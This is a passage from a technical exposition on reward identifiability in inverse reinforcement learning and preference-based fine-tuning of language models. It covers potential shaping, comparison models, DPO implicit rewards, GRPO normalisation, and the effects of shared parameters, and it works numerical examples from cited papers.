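Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove that the log-policy gives the same difference in value between any two policies as the true reward does, as long as the transition probabilities and discount factor stay the same. In the example, the soft-optimal policy has an expected return of 1.55 under the true reward and −0.62 under the log-policy, while always going left returns 1 and −1.17. The difference is 0.55 in both cases. The units are a convention, because an agent with twice the reward and twice the temperature behaves identically, so van der Laan and colleagues fix the temperature at 1. They also treat the discount factor as known, because observed choices don't determine it without further assumptions.

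The log-policy also appears in methods that use neural networks. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that fitting a policy to demonstrations by maximum likelihood is equivalent to a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning in which the candidate rewards are multiples of log-policies. Supervised fine-tuning of a language model on example responses therefore learns a reward in this sense, but the reward contains no information beyond the policy itself.

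Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, introduced by Fu and colleagues in 2017, is designed to separate the reward from shaping. It trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's transitions from those of a learned policy, and builds the classifier's score from a reward term and a shaping term. Kang shows that with deterministic transitions and perfect training, the combined score equals the expert's log-policy, which can already be estimated from how often the expert chooses each action. Isolating the reward requires further assumptions, including that the reward depends only on the state and that the transitions connect the states in a suitable way. If any of these assumptions fails, the shaping ambiguity returns.

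### Learning from comparisons

Comparisons can determine a reward more precisely than behaviour does. Skalse and colleagues consider a judge who follows the Bradley-Terry model and compares fragments of trajectories. A fragment can be a single step or empty, and an empty fragment has a return of zero. The judge prefers a step with reward R to the empty fragment with probability σ(R). In the two-step example, the last step has a reward of 2, so the judge prefers it to the empty fragment 88 per cent of the time, and the log-odds of that frequency recover the reward. Such comparisons determine the reward of every possible transition exactly, leaving no ambiguity from shaping. But they require people to compare isolated steps with nothing, which is an unnatural judgement to make.

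By comparing each whole trajectory with a single reference trajectory, the learner can find every return up to a common constant. Shaping lowers each return by the potential of the starting state, so it changes only comparisons between trajectories whose starting states have different potentials. The learner therefore can't tell from whole-trajectory comparisons when a reward arrives. A judge who prefers going right 69 per cent of the time could be responding to a reward of 2 on the second step or 1.8 on the first.

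A judge who never makes mistakes provides less information than one whose error rate depends on the difference in reward. Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 1, or gamble on equal chances of 3 and 0. The gamble is worth 1.5 on average, so it is better. The infallible judge ranks the outcomes 3, 1, 0. If the top reward were 1.5 instead of 3, the ranking would be the same, but the gamble would be worth only 0.75 and the sure reward would be better. The learner therefore cannot work out which action to take from any number of these comparisons. A Bradley-Terry judge would prefer the top outcome to the sure one 88 per cent of the time if the top reward were 3, and 62 per cent of the time if it were 1.5.

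The problem arises only when outcomes are uncertain, because in a deterministic environment the agent can choose the highest-ranked trajectory from its starting state. In some environments, an infallible judge can also reveal the sizes of rewards indirectly. At γ = 0.9, two successive rewards of 1 give a discounted return of 1.9, so if the judge is indifferent between them and a single larger reward, the larger one is 1.9 times as big as each. The judge could also compare gambles directly. If the judge is indifferent between a sure 1 and a one-in-three chance of 3 (otherwise nothing), the second reward is three times the first. Skalse and colleagues use von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem on choices between gambles to show that such comparisons determine the returns up to a scale factor and an added constant.

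The extra information in noisy comparisons depends on the exact form of the noise. If a judge made mistakes 10 per cent of the time regardless of the gap in reward between the options, the judge would choose the better option 90 per cent of the time (and either option 50 per cent of the time in a tie), so the learner could infer only the order. If the errors followed a normal curve instead of a logistic one, the judge would choose the better option 97.7 per cent of the time when the gap was 2, and a learner who assumed the Bradley-Terry model would infer a gap of 3.8.

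The theorem also assumes that each pair is judged an unlimited number of times. After 100 judgements of the choice between left and right, the estimated gap of 0.8 would have a standard error of about 0.2. Larger gaps are harder to measure because their size has to be estimated from rare mistakes. With a gap of 5, there is about an even chance that 100 judgements contain no mistakes, in which case the best-fitting gap is infinite. If a data set contains each pair only once, each judgement shows which option won but not the size of the gap, so a learner can estimate frequencies only by pooling pairs that it treats as similar.

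Collecting enough pairs is also infeasible for language models, even though the proof requires comparing each trajectory with only one other. The theorem on noisy comparisons still holds for text, but it reveals little about the rewards that fit a real data set.

### From finite tables to general state spaces

The identification proof for soft-optimal policies does not need a finite table. Taking logarithms of action probabilities, subtracting them and substituting into the Bellman equation all work when the state is continuous, such as a robot's position. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give the proof for a very broad class of state and action spaces, with a finite number of steps and rewards that depend on state and action. They show that two rewards lead to the same distribution over soft-optimal trajectories exactly when they differ by potential shaping, except on sets that these trajectories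 visit with probability zero.

The exception is unavoidable in a continuous space, where any single exact position may have probability zero. It also doesn't depend on what the expert wants. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour find that all soft-optimal policies in an environment miss the same sets, because each policy gives every action a positive probability. In a finite table, these sets contain only the states that no policy can reach from the starting distribution, so there is no exception if every state is reachable.

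In theory, the exception is equally small for text. A soft-optimal writer would give every token some probability at every point, so any continuation of a possible prompt would eventually appear. The guarantee therefore formally transfers to language models. But the theorem assumes access to the exact distribution of trajectories, while a learner has only a sample, so the learner's unvisited set is everything missing from that sample.

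In a table with 100 states and 4 actions, 10,000 observed steps provide an average of 25 visits to each state-action pair, and longer observation will cover any pairs that are missing. A million responses of 100 tokens each contain at most 10⁸ different combinations of a text and its next token, while roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ are possible for a single prompt. The data provide no direct evidence about the reward of any other combination.

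The proof requires the probability of each action in each state. A learner with a table can estimate these probabilities by counting, but this is a problem even in visited states, because few of them recur. After the first few tokens of a response, most texts in a data set occur only once, so a table fitted by maximum likelihood would give the observed next token a probability of 1 and all others a probability of 0. With the log-policy as the reward and a vocabulary of 50,000, the observed token would have a reward of 0 and the other 49,999 would each have a reward of minus infinity. A neural network gives more sensible values by generalising from other texts, but the identification theorem does not cover that generalisation.

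The probabilities of rare tokens remain hard to measure even when a state recurs. Suppose a data set contains 100,000 continuations of the same text. A token with a probability of one in a million probably won't appear among them, and neither will one with a probability of one in a trillion. Their log-policy rewards are −13.8 and −27.6, but the data provide little evidence to distinguish the two.

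### What a finite sample requires

Because behaviour never singles out one reward, some researchers try to estimate the feasible reward set, which contains every reward that would explain the behaviour. In *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) studied a learner that can sample any state and action in a finite problem. They proved that the number of samples it needs for a given accuracy grows at least in proportion to the number of states times the number of actions. Some of these samples are needed to estimate the transition probabilities, which are already known for text. But the feasible set also depends on what the expert does in each state, so a learner without further assumptions would have to observe the expert in every state.

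A learner who wants a single reward from the set has to add assumptions. According to Shehab and colleagues, there is generally no consensus on how to choose. Their method is for rewards that vary over time, where the ambiguity recurs at every step. It looks for either the reward that changes least often or one that combines as few features as possible. They prove that an efficient algorithm solves the first of these problems exactly, but the data can't show whether the expert's real reward was the simplest one.

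Some quantities, such as the difference in value between two policies, are the same for every reward in the equivalence class, so estimating them doesn't require choosing one reward. Van der Laan and colleagues estimate such quantities with valid confidence intervals, and they allow flexible machine-learning methods to estimate the policy. They assume that every action has at least some fixed positive probability in every state, and that the densities of states and transitions also stay above a positive minimum. With 50,000 possible tokens, the minimum action probability could be at most 0.00002, and language models give many tokens far less. The condition on transitions fails because adding a token to a text leads to exactly one new text. The log-policy identity still holds in that case, but the confidence intervals are no longer justified.

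Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour avoid the requirement to cover all states by restricting the reward to a weighted sum of d known features, which could be hand-written or come from a pretrained network. If the expert is soft-optimal for such a reward and transitions are deterministic, as they are for text, the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to d/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. The number of states doesn't appear in this rate. But the features have to stay fixed, and they leave extending the theory to more general rewards to future work.

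The theorem's error measure brings back the requirement for coverage. It counts error in each combination of features according to how much that combination varies in a soft-optimal agent's behaviour, so error in a feature that rarely appears there hardly counts. Bounding the error in such a feature's own reward weight requires dividing by this small variation. If the agent chooses among complete responses, a feature present in half of its responses has a variance of 0.25, and one present in a millionth of them has a variance of about 0.000001. Estimating the rare feature's weight equally well would take about 250,000 times as many demonstrations.

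## Which rewards are equivalent for a language model

For a language model, the tabular results simplify if a complete response counts as a single action. The response then ends the episode, where the potential is zero, so the shaping term γΦ(s') − Φ(s) reduces to −Φ(x), which depends only on the prompt x. As Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution*, potential shaping in this setting is exactly a prompt-only shift, which adds the same number to the rewards of all responses to a prompt.

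Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the preferences between those responses, so comparisons can't identify that constant. Exact preference probabilities determine the rest of the reward. They are enough to find the optimal policy under the KL-regularised objective, because the constant doesn't affect which policy is best.

### Recovering the reward from the optimal policy

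For a given prompt, the KL-regularised objective is the expectation under π of r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), where π_ref is the reference policy. Define

Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) and π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where the sum runs over all responses. Writing the reward in terms of π\* turns the objective into

β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero only when π = π\*, so π\* is the unique optimum. Any other policy falls short by β KL(π ‖ π\*). Taking logarithms in the definition of π\* gives the reward:

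r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

No one can compute Z(x) for a real model, because it is a sum over all possible responses. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) built *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) on this cancellation. DPO substitutes β log(π/π_ref) for the reward in the Bradley-Terry model and adjusts the policy to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. For a preferred response y₁ and a rejected response y₂, the loss is

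−log σ(β log(π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)))

The quantity β log(π/π_ref) is known as the implicit reward.

Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. They prove in two lemmas that equivalent rewards give the same preference probabilities, including for rankings of more than two responses, and the same KL-regularised optimal policy. Their theorem states that if β is positive and the reference policy gives every response a positive probability, each equivalence class contains a reward of the form β log(π/π_ref) for some policy π. A further proposition shows that each class contains only one such reward, the one for which Z(x) = 1. DPO's formula can therefore represent any set of preferences that a Bradley-Terry reward could produce.

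The formula for r also gives the converse of the second lemma. If two rewards have the same optimal policy, they can differ only in β log Z(x), which depends only on the prompt. Comparisons therefore fail to distinguish two rewards exactly when both rewards have the same optimal policy.

These results concern the optimum, which algorithms may not reach. "Direct Preference Optimization" (2023) also trained a small language model to write positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward. DPO obtained more reward at each KL distance than proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, even when PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores. Both methods have the same optimum in theory, so PPO's shortfall must come from the optimisation.

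### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 1, 0 and −1. At β = 1, the weights π_ref exp(r/β) are 1.359, 0.3 and 0.074, and their sum Z is 1.733. Dividing by Z gives optimal probabilities of about 0.784, 0.173 and 0.042. The implicit rewards are 0.45, −0.55 and −1.55. Each is the true reward minus log Z, which is about 0.55. Adding 7 to every reward multiplies the three weights and their sum by the same factor, so the probabilities and implicit rewards stay the same.

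The absolute level of an implicit reward therefore carries no information about quality, since the comparisons constrain only the gap between two responses' rewards. The average implicit reward over the reference policy's responses is −β KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is negative as soon as the policy has changed. In *From r to Q\**, Rafailov and colleagues trained a fine-tuned 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. The implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected summaries both fell, while the gap between them grew. Practitioners had already noticed this pattern, and the paper uses the negative average to explain it.

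Doubling the rewards to 2, 0 and −2 keeps the ranking but changes the optimal probabilities to about 0.919, 0.075 and 0.007. Halving β would have the same effect. Without the KL penalty, the optimal policy would always give the first response, whatever the scale of the rewards. Lamparth and colleagues point out that, with the penalty, two reward models that rank every pair of responses identically can still lead to different policies. This is one reason why a reward model's accuracy doesn't determine the policy it will produce.

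Tuning β can undo a uniform change of scale, but not an uneven one. If the middle response had a reward of 0.9 instead of 0, the ranking would stay the same, but the optimal probabilities would be 0.626, 0.340 and 0.034, and no value of β would restore the original probabilities. A single β also cannot correct a reward model whose scale varies from prompt to prompt.

Noisy comparisons do determine the reward's scale, but only in units of the judges' noise. If noisier judges gave preferences with half the log-odds, the learned rewards would be half as large, and the same β would keep the policy closer to the reference.

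Some common training techniques also break the invariance to prompt-only shifts. Lamparth and colleagues mention reward whitening, which PPO implementations use to standardise rewards. Suppose a batch contains two prompts, each with three responses whose rewards are 1, 0 and −1. The standard deviation of the six rewards is 0.82. Adding 7 to the rewards for the second prompt raises the standard deviation to 3.59. Whitening divides the rewards by the standard deviation, so every gap between responses becomes 4.4 times smaller than it would be without the shift. This has the same effect as multiplying β by 4.4.

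### What group normalisation changes

GRPO computes advantages by standardising rewards separately for each prompt. It subtracts the group's mean, which removes any shift that depends only on the prompt, and divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes the scale. The KL-regularised optimum depends on the scale but not on such a shift. *SetGRPO* (2026) checks both properties on fixed groups of responses and finds that shifting all the rewards in a group or multiplying them by a positive number leaves the training coefficients unchanged. Changes specific to individual responses can alter the coefficients.

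The scale of the reward therefore no longer affects the balance between reward and KL penalty. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) derives the policies that GRPO no longer changes, ignoring its clipping of large updates. With large groups, dividing by the standard deviation has the same effect as multiplying β by it. As the policy concentrates on fewer responses, the standard deviation falls and the penalty weakens. In the three-response example, the standard deviation falls from 0.78 under the reference policy to 0.50 at the end of training.

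GRPO's final policy also has a different form from the RLHF optimum. It satisfies

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) / (1 − A(x, y)/β)

where A(x, y) is the expected advantage of the response under that same policy. The exponential disappears because the gradient of GRPO's penalty matches that of the KL divergence with its two arguments swapped. The table applies both formulas to the example at β = 1. Each cell gives the final probabilities of the three responses.

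| Rewards | KL-regularised optimum | GRPO, large groups | GRPO, groups of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, −1 | 0.784, 0.173, 0.042 | 0.841, 0.115, 0.043 | 0.707, 0.187, 0.106 |
| 8, 7, 6 | 0.784, 0.173, 0.042 | 0.841, 0.115, 0.043 | 0.707, 0.187, 0.106 |
| 2, 0, −2 | 0.919, 0.075, 0.007 | 0.841, 0.115, 0.043 | 0.707, 0.187, 0.106 |
| 1, 0.9, −1 | 0.626, 0.340, 0.034 | 0.679, 0.291, 0.030 | 0.707, 0.187, 0.106 |

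In a group of two, the better response always has an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1, so only the ranking matters. Training then ignores what noisy comparisons show about how much better one response is than the other. Larger groups preserve the relative sizes of the gaps within a prompt but not between prompts, so a prompt whose responses are almost equally good has as much influence as one whose responses differ greatly.

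Some developers have changed this part of the algorithm. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) reports that the OLMo 3 models omit the division by the standard deviation, to avoid amplifying small differences on questions that are too easy or too hard. Mistral's Magistral subtracts the group mean but divides by the standard deviation of a larger batch, which preserves the relative scale of different prompts. Both also drop the KL penalty that the reward would otherwise be weighed against, so the reward's overall scale mainly affects the size of the updates. Vojnovic and Yun show that if developers keep the penalty, omitting the division and correcting the penalty's gradient restores an optimum like that of standard RLHF.

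Normalising a sum of rewards can't correct their relative scale. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) describes this problem for a system that adds yes-or-no checklist scores to the unbounded output of a reward model. If the reward model's scores vary much more than the checklist's, they dominate the sum, and dividing the sum by its standard deviation doesn't change that. The paper proposes putting the rewards on a common scale before adding them, using statistics from the fine-tuned model's responses collected before GRPO starts.

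### Credit among tokens

In the token-level MDP, comparisons of complete responses depend only on the total of the token rewards.

Suppose that two token-level rewards, r₁ and r₂, have the same total for every complete response. Starting from the prompt, keep a running sum of r₂ − r₁ as the text grows, and let D(s) be the sum when the text is s. Because the model only ever appends tokens, there is exactly one way to arrive at any given text, so D(s) depends on nothing but the text. If adding token a to s produces s', then

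r₂(s, a) − r₁(s, a) = D(s') − D(s)

This is potential shaping with D as the potential and γ = 1. D is zero at the prompt and, because the totals are equal, zero again at the end of every response. If the totals differ by a constant c(x) for each prompt, the potential is D(s) − c(x). Conversely, shaping terms always cancel along a complete response except for the potential of the prompt.

Comparisons of complete responses to the same prompt therefore determine a token-level reward only up to potential shaping. The data leave one number, the potential, undetermined for each unfinished text. Skalse and colleagues found slightly less ambiguity for comparisons of whole trajectories, where the potential had to be the same in every starting state. Here it can differ between prompts, because no one compares responses to different prompts.

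Suppose the three responses in the example are "Yes, definitely", "Yes, maybe" and "No", and each word is one token. The reference policy then starts with "Yes" 80 per cent of the time and continues with "definitely" in 62.5 per cent of those cases. The table shows three token-level rewards that fit the same comparisons.

| Token | Reward on the last token | Early credit | DPO log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
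| "Yes" | 0 | 1 | 0.18 |
| "definitely" | 1 | 0 | 0.27 |
| "maybe" | 0 | −1 | −0.73 |
| "No" | −1 | −1 | −1.55 |

In every column, "Yes, definitely" scores 1 more than "Yes, maybe", which scores 1 more than "No". All three rewards have the same KL-regularised optimum, but they differ in whether "Yes" is rewarded and whether "maybe" is penalised.

The first column is the usual convention in RLHF, and *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) adopts it too. A policy-gradient method can work without dividing credit more finely. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) presents a theorem that requires only the total reward of each response.

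DPO produces the last column. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the implicit reward splits naturally into one term per token. Rafailov and colleagues prove that for the optimal policy each term equals

β log(π\*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = r(s, a) + V(s') − V(s)

where V is the soft value function, with the KL penalty included. This is the true reward after shaping with V as the potential. In the example, V is 0.55 at the prompt and 0.73 after "Yes", so "Yes" gets a credit of 0.18 even if the reward is all on the last token. They also prove that token-level log-ratios can represent every equivalence class of token-level rewards.

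DPO therefore selects one member of the class, and the reference policy influences which one. Suppose the rewards stay the same, but the reference policy follows "Yes" with "definitely" only 10 per cent of the time. The log-ratio for "definitely" then rises from 0.27 to 0.84, and the log-ratio for "Yes" falls slightly to 0.15. People's preferences haven't changed, so the token scores of a DPO model can't directly measure how much people value each token. At best, they measure how much each token improves the prospects of a policy that has to stay close to the reference.

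Even so, these scores can be informative. Rafailov and colleagues took a summary of a Reddit post about a job offer and introduced two errors, changing the salary to 250,000 and the job to a management position. The log-ratios of their DPO model flagged the erroneous words, while the scores of the other tokens stayed much the same. They describe this evidence as qualitative and call for a large-scale study.

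Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested such scores more systematically in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*. They argue that token-level credit is only weakly identified, since many ways of dividing it among tokens fit the same totals. This is compatible with the proposition that each class has only one reward of the DPO form, because that proposition assumes a perfect fit on every possible response, whereas a real data set constrains the reward only on the responses it contains.

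They compared a DPO reward model with a model that learns to predict from an unfinished solution whether the final answer will be correct. Both learned only from complete solutions that an automatic checker had marked right or wrong. With 8 billion parameters, the two were almost equally good at choosing the best of several complete solutions, with average accuracies of 46.7 and 46.8 per cent. At locating the mistaken step in a solution, the DPO model had an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 42.4, compared with 45.6 for the other model. With 0.6 billion parameters, the DPO model was slightly worse at choosing solutions (26.3 against 28.1 per cent) and much worse at locating mistakes (27.8 against 39.1).

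One would expect this result if training on complete solutions determines the total reward much better than its division among steps. However, the error-finding test used solutions in a different format from the training data, while the selection test used solutions from the same model as the training data. Part of the gap may therefore reflect poor generalisation to new formats, a known weakness of implicit rewards.

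The division of credit also affected training. Gao and colleagues added each model's token-level signals to GRPO, which otherwise used only the correctness of the final answer. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 14.5 per cent without token-level signals, 14.0 with the DPO model's signals and 16.3 with signals from the model trained on unfinished solutions. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the corresponding figures were 33.5, 34.3 and 36.3. The learned signals also contain errors, so these results don't isolate the effect of choosing a different potential.

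### Where the derivation stops

The derivation for tokens relies on each state having only one history. This is true if the state is the entire text, but not if the model loses part of it. Suppose a context window drops the beginning of a long response, so that a text starting with "Yes" and another starting with "No" lead to the same state. Moving a reward for "Yes" to the end of the response would require this state to have a different potential for each history. Comparisons then leave less freedom in dividing credit among tokens, but token-level rewards also become less expressive. If people prefer responses whose conclusion agrees with their opening, no reward that depends only on the truncated text and the next token can reproduce their judgements.

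The same problem arises for agents that use tools if the state is the content of a computer's files instead of the full transcript. A command that resets the files returns the agent to an earlier state, so many histories can lead to the same state. The potential depends only on the state, so it also returns to its earlier value, and shaping can't change the total reward for the loop.

Tools with random results cause a further problem, even when the state contains the full transcript. For example, an agent might send a query to a search tool that returns a useful page half of the time, after which the episode ends. The reward is 1 for a useful page and 0 otherwise, so a Bradley-Terry judge prefers the transcript with the useful page 73 per cent of the time. But the agent wrote the same query in both cases, so the two log-ratios are equal and DPO predicts 50 per cent whatever the policy. Including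 the tool's output in the log-ratio would improve the fit only by training the model to assign more probability to useful pages. Rafailov and colleagues suggest applying DPO to agents that browse the web, but their proof assumes that each action has only one possible result.

Finally, the formula for the optimal policy π\* assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over responses. Rafailov and colleagues derive it for a "general non-parametric policy class", and a neural network with shared parameters doesn't define such a class. If the network can't represent π\*, its log-ratios need not recover the reward, even with unlimited data and exact optimisation. Even then, adding a function of the prompt alone to the reward doesn't change which of the network's possible policies is optimal.

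## What the theorems lose when parameters are shared

A neural network's scores all depend on the same parameters, so improving the fit on one prompt also changes the scores on others. To first order, the change in another score is proportional to the inner product of the two scores' gradients. Table entries share no parameters, so updating one doesn't change the others.

Sharing also changes the best fit. With unlimited Bradley-Terry data, a table matches the true preference probability p for every pair of responses. A network's best fit only has to satisfy one equation for each parameter θ:

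Σ n (p − σ(Δ)) ∂Δ/∂θ = 0

The sum runs over pairs of responses, n is the number of times a pair appears in the data, and Δ is the fitted difference in reward. Errors on different pairs can cancel, and how often each pair appears determines which errors stay large.

### Two prompts with one parameter

Suppose prompts A and B each have two responses, and one parameter θ is the fitted reward difference between the two responses for both prompts. The true difference is +2 for A and −1 for B, so people prefer the first response 88 per cent of the time for A and 27 per cent for B. The best fit makes σ(θ) the average of these two probabilities, weighted by how often each prompt appears.

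| Share of data on prompt A | Fitted θ | Predicted preference for the first response | Ranked wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.51 | 82% | Prompt B |
| 50% | 0.30 | 57% | Prompt B |
| 10% | −0.71 | 33% | Prompt A |

A table would recover +2 and −1 in every row. The shared parameter always gets one prompt's ranking wrong, and which one depends on whether prompt A makes up more than 38 per cent of the data. Collecting more data in the same proportions only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong value of θ.

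The identification theorem for noisy comparisons remains true when parameters are shared, since the preference frequencies still determine both differences. But the fitted model no longer recovers those differences without realizability, the assumption that the true reward (or policy) belongs to the class of functions being fitted. If this assumption holds, the true reward makes every error in the equation zero, whatever the frequencies, so sharing parameters does no harm in the limit of unlimited data that cover every pair.

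In the example, a second parameter would be enough to separate the two prompts. A reward model with billions of parameters could do this easily, so a larger network makes this particular failure less likely. But no network has a parameter for each of the 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses to a prompt, so realizability is always an assumption about the true reward, and nobody can check it without knowing that reward.

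### Errors that a larger network cannot remove

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, separate three sources of error: a network that can't represent the best available reward, a finite sample, and preferences that no reward can reproduce. They prove that enlarging a network of a standard type can make the first error as small as desired but leaves the third unchanged.

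That error would affect a table as well. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of preferring one response to another is a difference between two scores, so around any three responses the log-odds must sum to zero:

f(y₁, y₂) + f(y₂, y₃) + f(y₃, y₁) = 0

If people prefer y₁ to y₂ 73 per cent of the time, and y₂ to y₃ equally often, both log-odds are 1. Under a Bradley-Terry reward, they must then prefer y₁ to y₃ with log-odds of 2, or 88 per cent of the time. If they actually prefer y₁ to y₃ only 73 per cent of the time, the ranking is still consistent, but no Bradley-Terry reward fits the frequencies. Wills and colleagues average the square of this discrepancy over random triples of responses, and prove that the average is zero exactly when a Bradley-Terry reward exists.

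They also bound the loss of accuracy, defined as the share of preferences for which the policy has shifted probability towards the preferred response, relative to the reference policy. Accuracy falls short of the best possible by at most √2 times the square root of the excess loss, which is the amount by which the expected training loss exceeds its minimum. The bound requires neither a table nor realizability, so it transfers to networks, but it can be loose. In the example with 90 per cent of the data on prompt A, the excess loss is 0.085, so the bound allows a shortfall of 41 percentage points, while the actual shortfall is 4.6 points. Wills and colleagues add that even high accuracy on this measure doesn't establish that the generated responses have improved, since both responses in a pair can lose probability while their ratio moves in the right direction.

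### DPO with a limited policy class

DPO's derivation assumes that the policy class contains the KL-regularised optimum. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) prove that when this assumption fails, DPO finds the implicit reward whose preference probabilities are closest to the true ones in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by its number of comparisons. The reward it learns therefore depends on which pairs the developers compared.

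Their main example has one prompt, one parameter θ, and three responses with rewards 3, 2 and 1. The policy gives these responses probabilities proportional to exp(−θ), exp(θ) and 1 respectively, so it can raise the probability of the best response relative to the worst only by lowering that of the middle one. The reference policy has θ = 0. The table shows the results for β = 1 with unlimited data and exact optimisation.

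| Method | θ | Best | Middle | Worst | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons middle against worst | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 1.85 |
| DPO, equal numbers of each comparison | −0.43 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 2.17 |
| RLHF with the true reward | −1.00 | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 2.42 |

In the second row, DPO correctly learns that the middle response beats the worst by 1. It can only express this by raising θ, which makes the best response the least likely of the three and leaves the policy worse than the one it started from. RLHF with an accurate reward model can't make the policy worse than the reference policy if the policy class contains the reference policy, because the reference policy has no KL penalty and any optimum must score at least as well.

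The reference policy in the example gives every response a probability of one third, so it satisfies the usual coverage condition. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that coverage by the reference policy isn't enough for DPO to find the best policy. The relative frequencies of the comparisons also matter, which they wouldn't with a tabular policy.

Limited policies also have larger equivalence classes of rewards. For large β, Gopalan and colleagues show that two rewards lead RLHF to the same policy exactly when, under the reference policy, their difference is uncorrelated with every direction in which the parameters can move the log-probabilities. In the three-response example, changing the worst response's reward does not change the RLHF policy, because a small change in θ leaves that response's probability almost unchanged. DPO is still fitted to the comparisons involving that response, and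 in the second row of the table those comparisons determine the whole result.

The same contrast appears in the two-prompt example. Suppose a policy must use the same log-odds for the first response on both prompts, the reference policy gives each response a probability of one half, and β = 1. Prompt A makes up 90 per cent of the comparisons but 10 per cent of the prompts on which the policy will be used. DPO gives log-odds of 1.51, as before. RLHF with an accurate reward model, trained on the prompts on which the policy will be used, averages the reward differences of 2 on prompt A and −1 on prompt B, which gives log-odds of 0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.7. Relative to always giving the second response, the average reward is −0.57 for DPO, −0.35 for the reference policy and −0.23 for RLHF.

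Gopalan and colleagues propose a correction called AuxDPO, which adds a free number to the implicit reward of each training response and penalises departures from changes that wouldn't affect the RLHF policy. These numbers can then account for the part of the true reward that the policy can't express. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference data set, and tested the answers it generated to the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro. Accuracy was 25.4 per cent before training, 27.1 after DPO and 39.3 after AuxDPO. When the training questions came from MMLU-Pro itself, accuracy was 46.6 per cent after DPO and 52.0 after AuxDPO.

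These gains fit the theory, but they don't show that correcting misspecification caused them. AuxDPO's free parameter for each response could also compensate for mislabelled comparisons, and the theoretical argument for AuxDPO assumes that the policy stays very close to the reference policy.

### When DPO and RLHF agree

RLHF uses one function class for rewards and another for policies, and either can be too small. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares RLHF with DPO in all four cases, where each class is either large enough or too small. It assumes unlimited data and exact optimisation, and measures performance by the KL-regularised objective under the true reward.

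| | Reward class contains the true reward | Reward class does not |
|---|---|---|
| Policy class contains the optimum | Both methods reach the optimum | DPO is at least as good |
| Policy class does not | RLHF is at least as good | Either can be better |

If the reward and policy classes are both too small but match each other, RLHF and DPO produce equally good policies. In the two-prompt example, a reward model with a single shared θ would learn θ = 1.51, and a policy with the same restriction, trained on that reward model with RLHF, would have the same error. RLHF and DPO remain equivalent, but both are wrong about prompt B. Shi and colleagues note that real classes often differ in size, as when InstructGPT used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to train a policy with 175 billion.

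In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove a stronger equivalence for matching reward and policy classes, which holds for any preference data set, however small. Suppose there is no reference policy and the reward class consists of exactly the log-probabilities of the policies in the policy class. The best-fitting reward is then the log-probability of some policy in the class, and that policy is soft-optimal for that reward, so RLHF yields the same policy as fitting one directly to the preferences. With a reference policy, their proof also needs realizability, meaning that the policy class must contain the policies that fit the data best among all possible policies, both with and without the reference term.

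They then tested whether the equivalence holds in practice, using Pythia language models and a data set of human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. The reward model started from the same checkpoint as the policy, learned from the same comparisons and had one additional linear layer. They used DPO for both offline and online training to keep the optimiser the same. The offline version trained on the human comparisons. The online version sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the current policy, ranked them with the reward model, and trained on the best and worst. Online training had a win rate 10 to 12 percentage points higher across data sets of different sizes, as judged by GPT-4o.

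The extra samples contain no new human judgements, so the advantage can't come from more information about preferences. Swamy and colleagues also found little improvement when they nearly tripled the number of prompts in online training, which is evidence against the idea that more samples simply make optimisation easier. They favour the explanation that a good reward is often simpler than the policy that maximises it, and that neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples. Fitting a reward first would then restrict the search to policies optimal for simple rewards. On this account, training can find the right function more easily in one class than in another, even when the two classes contain equivalent functions.

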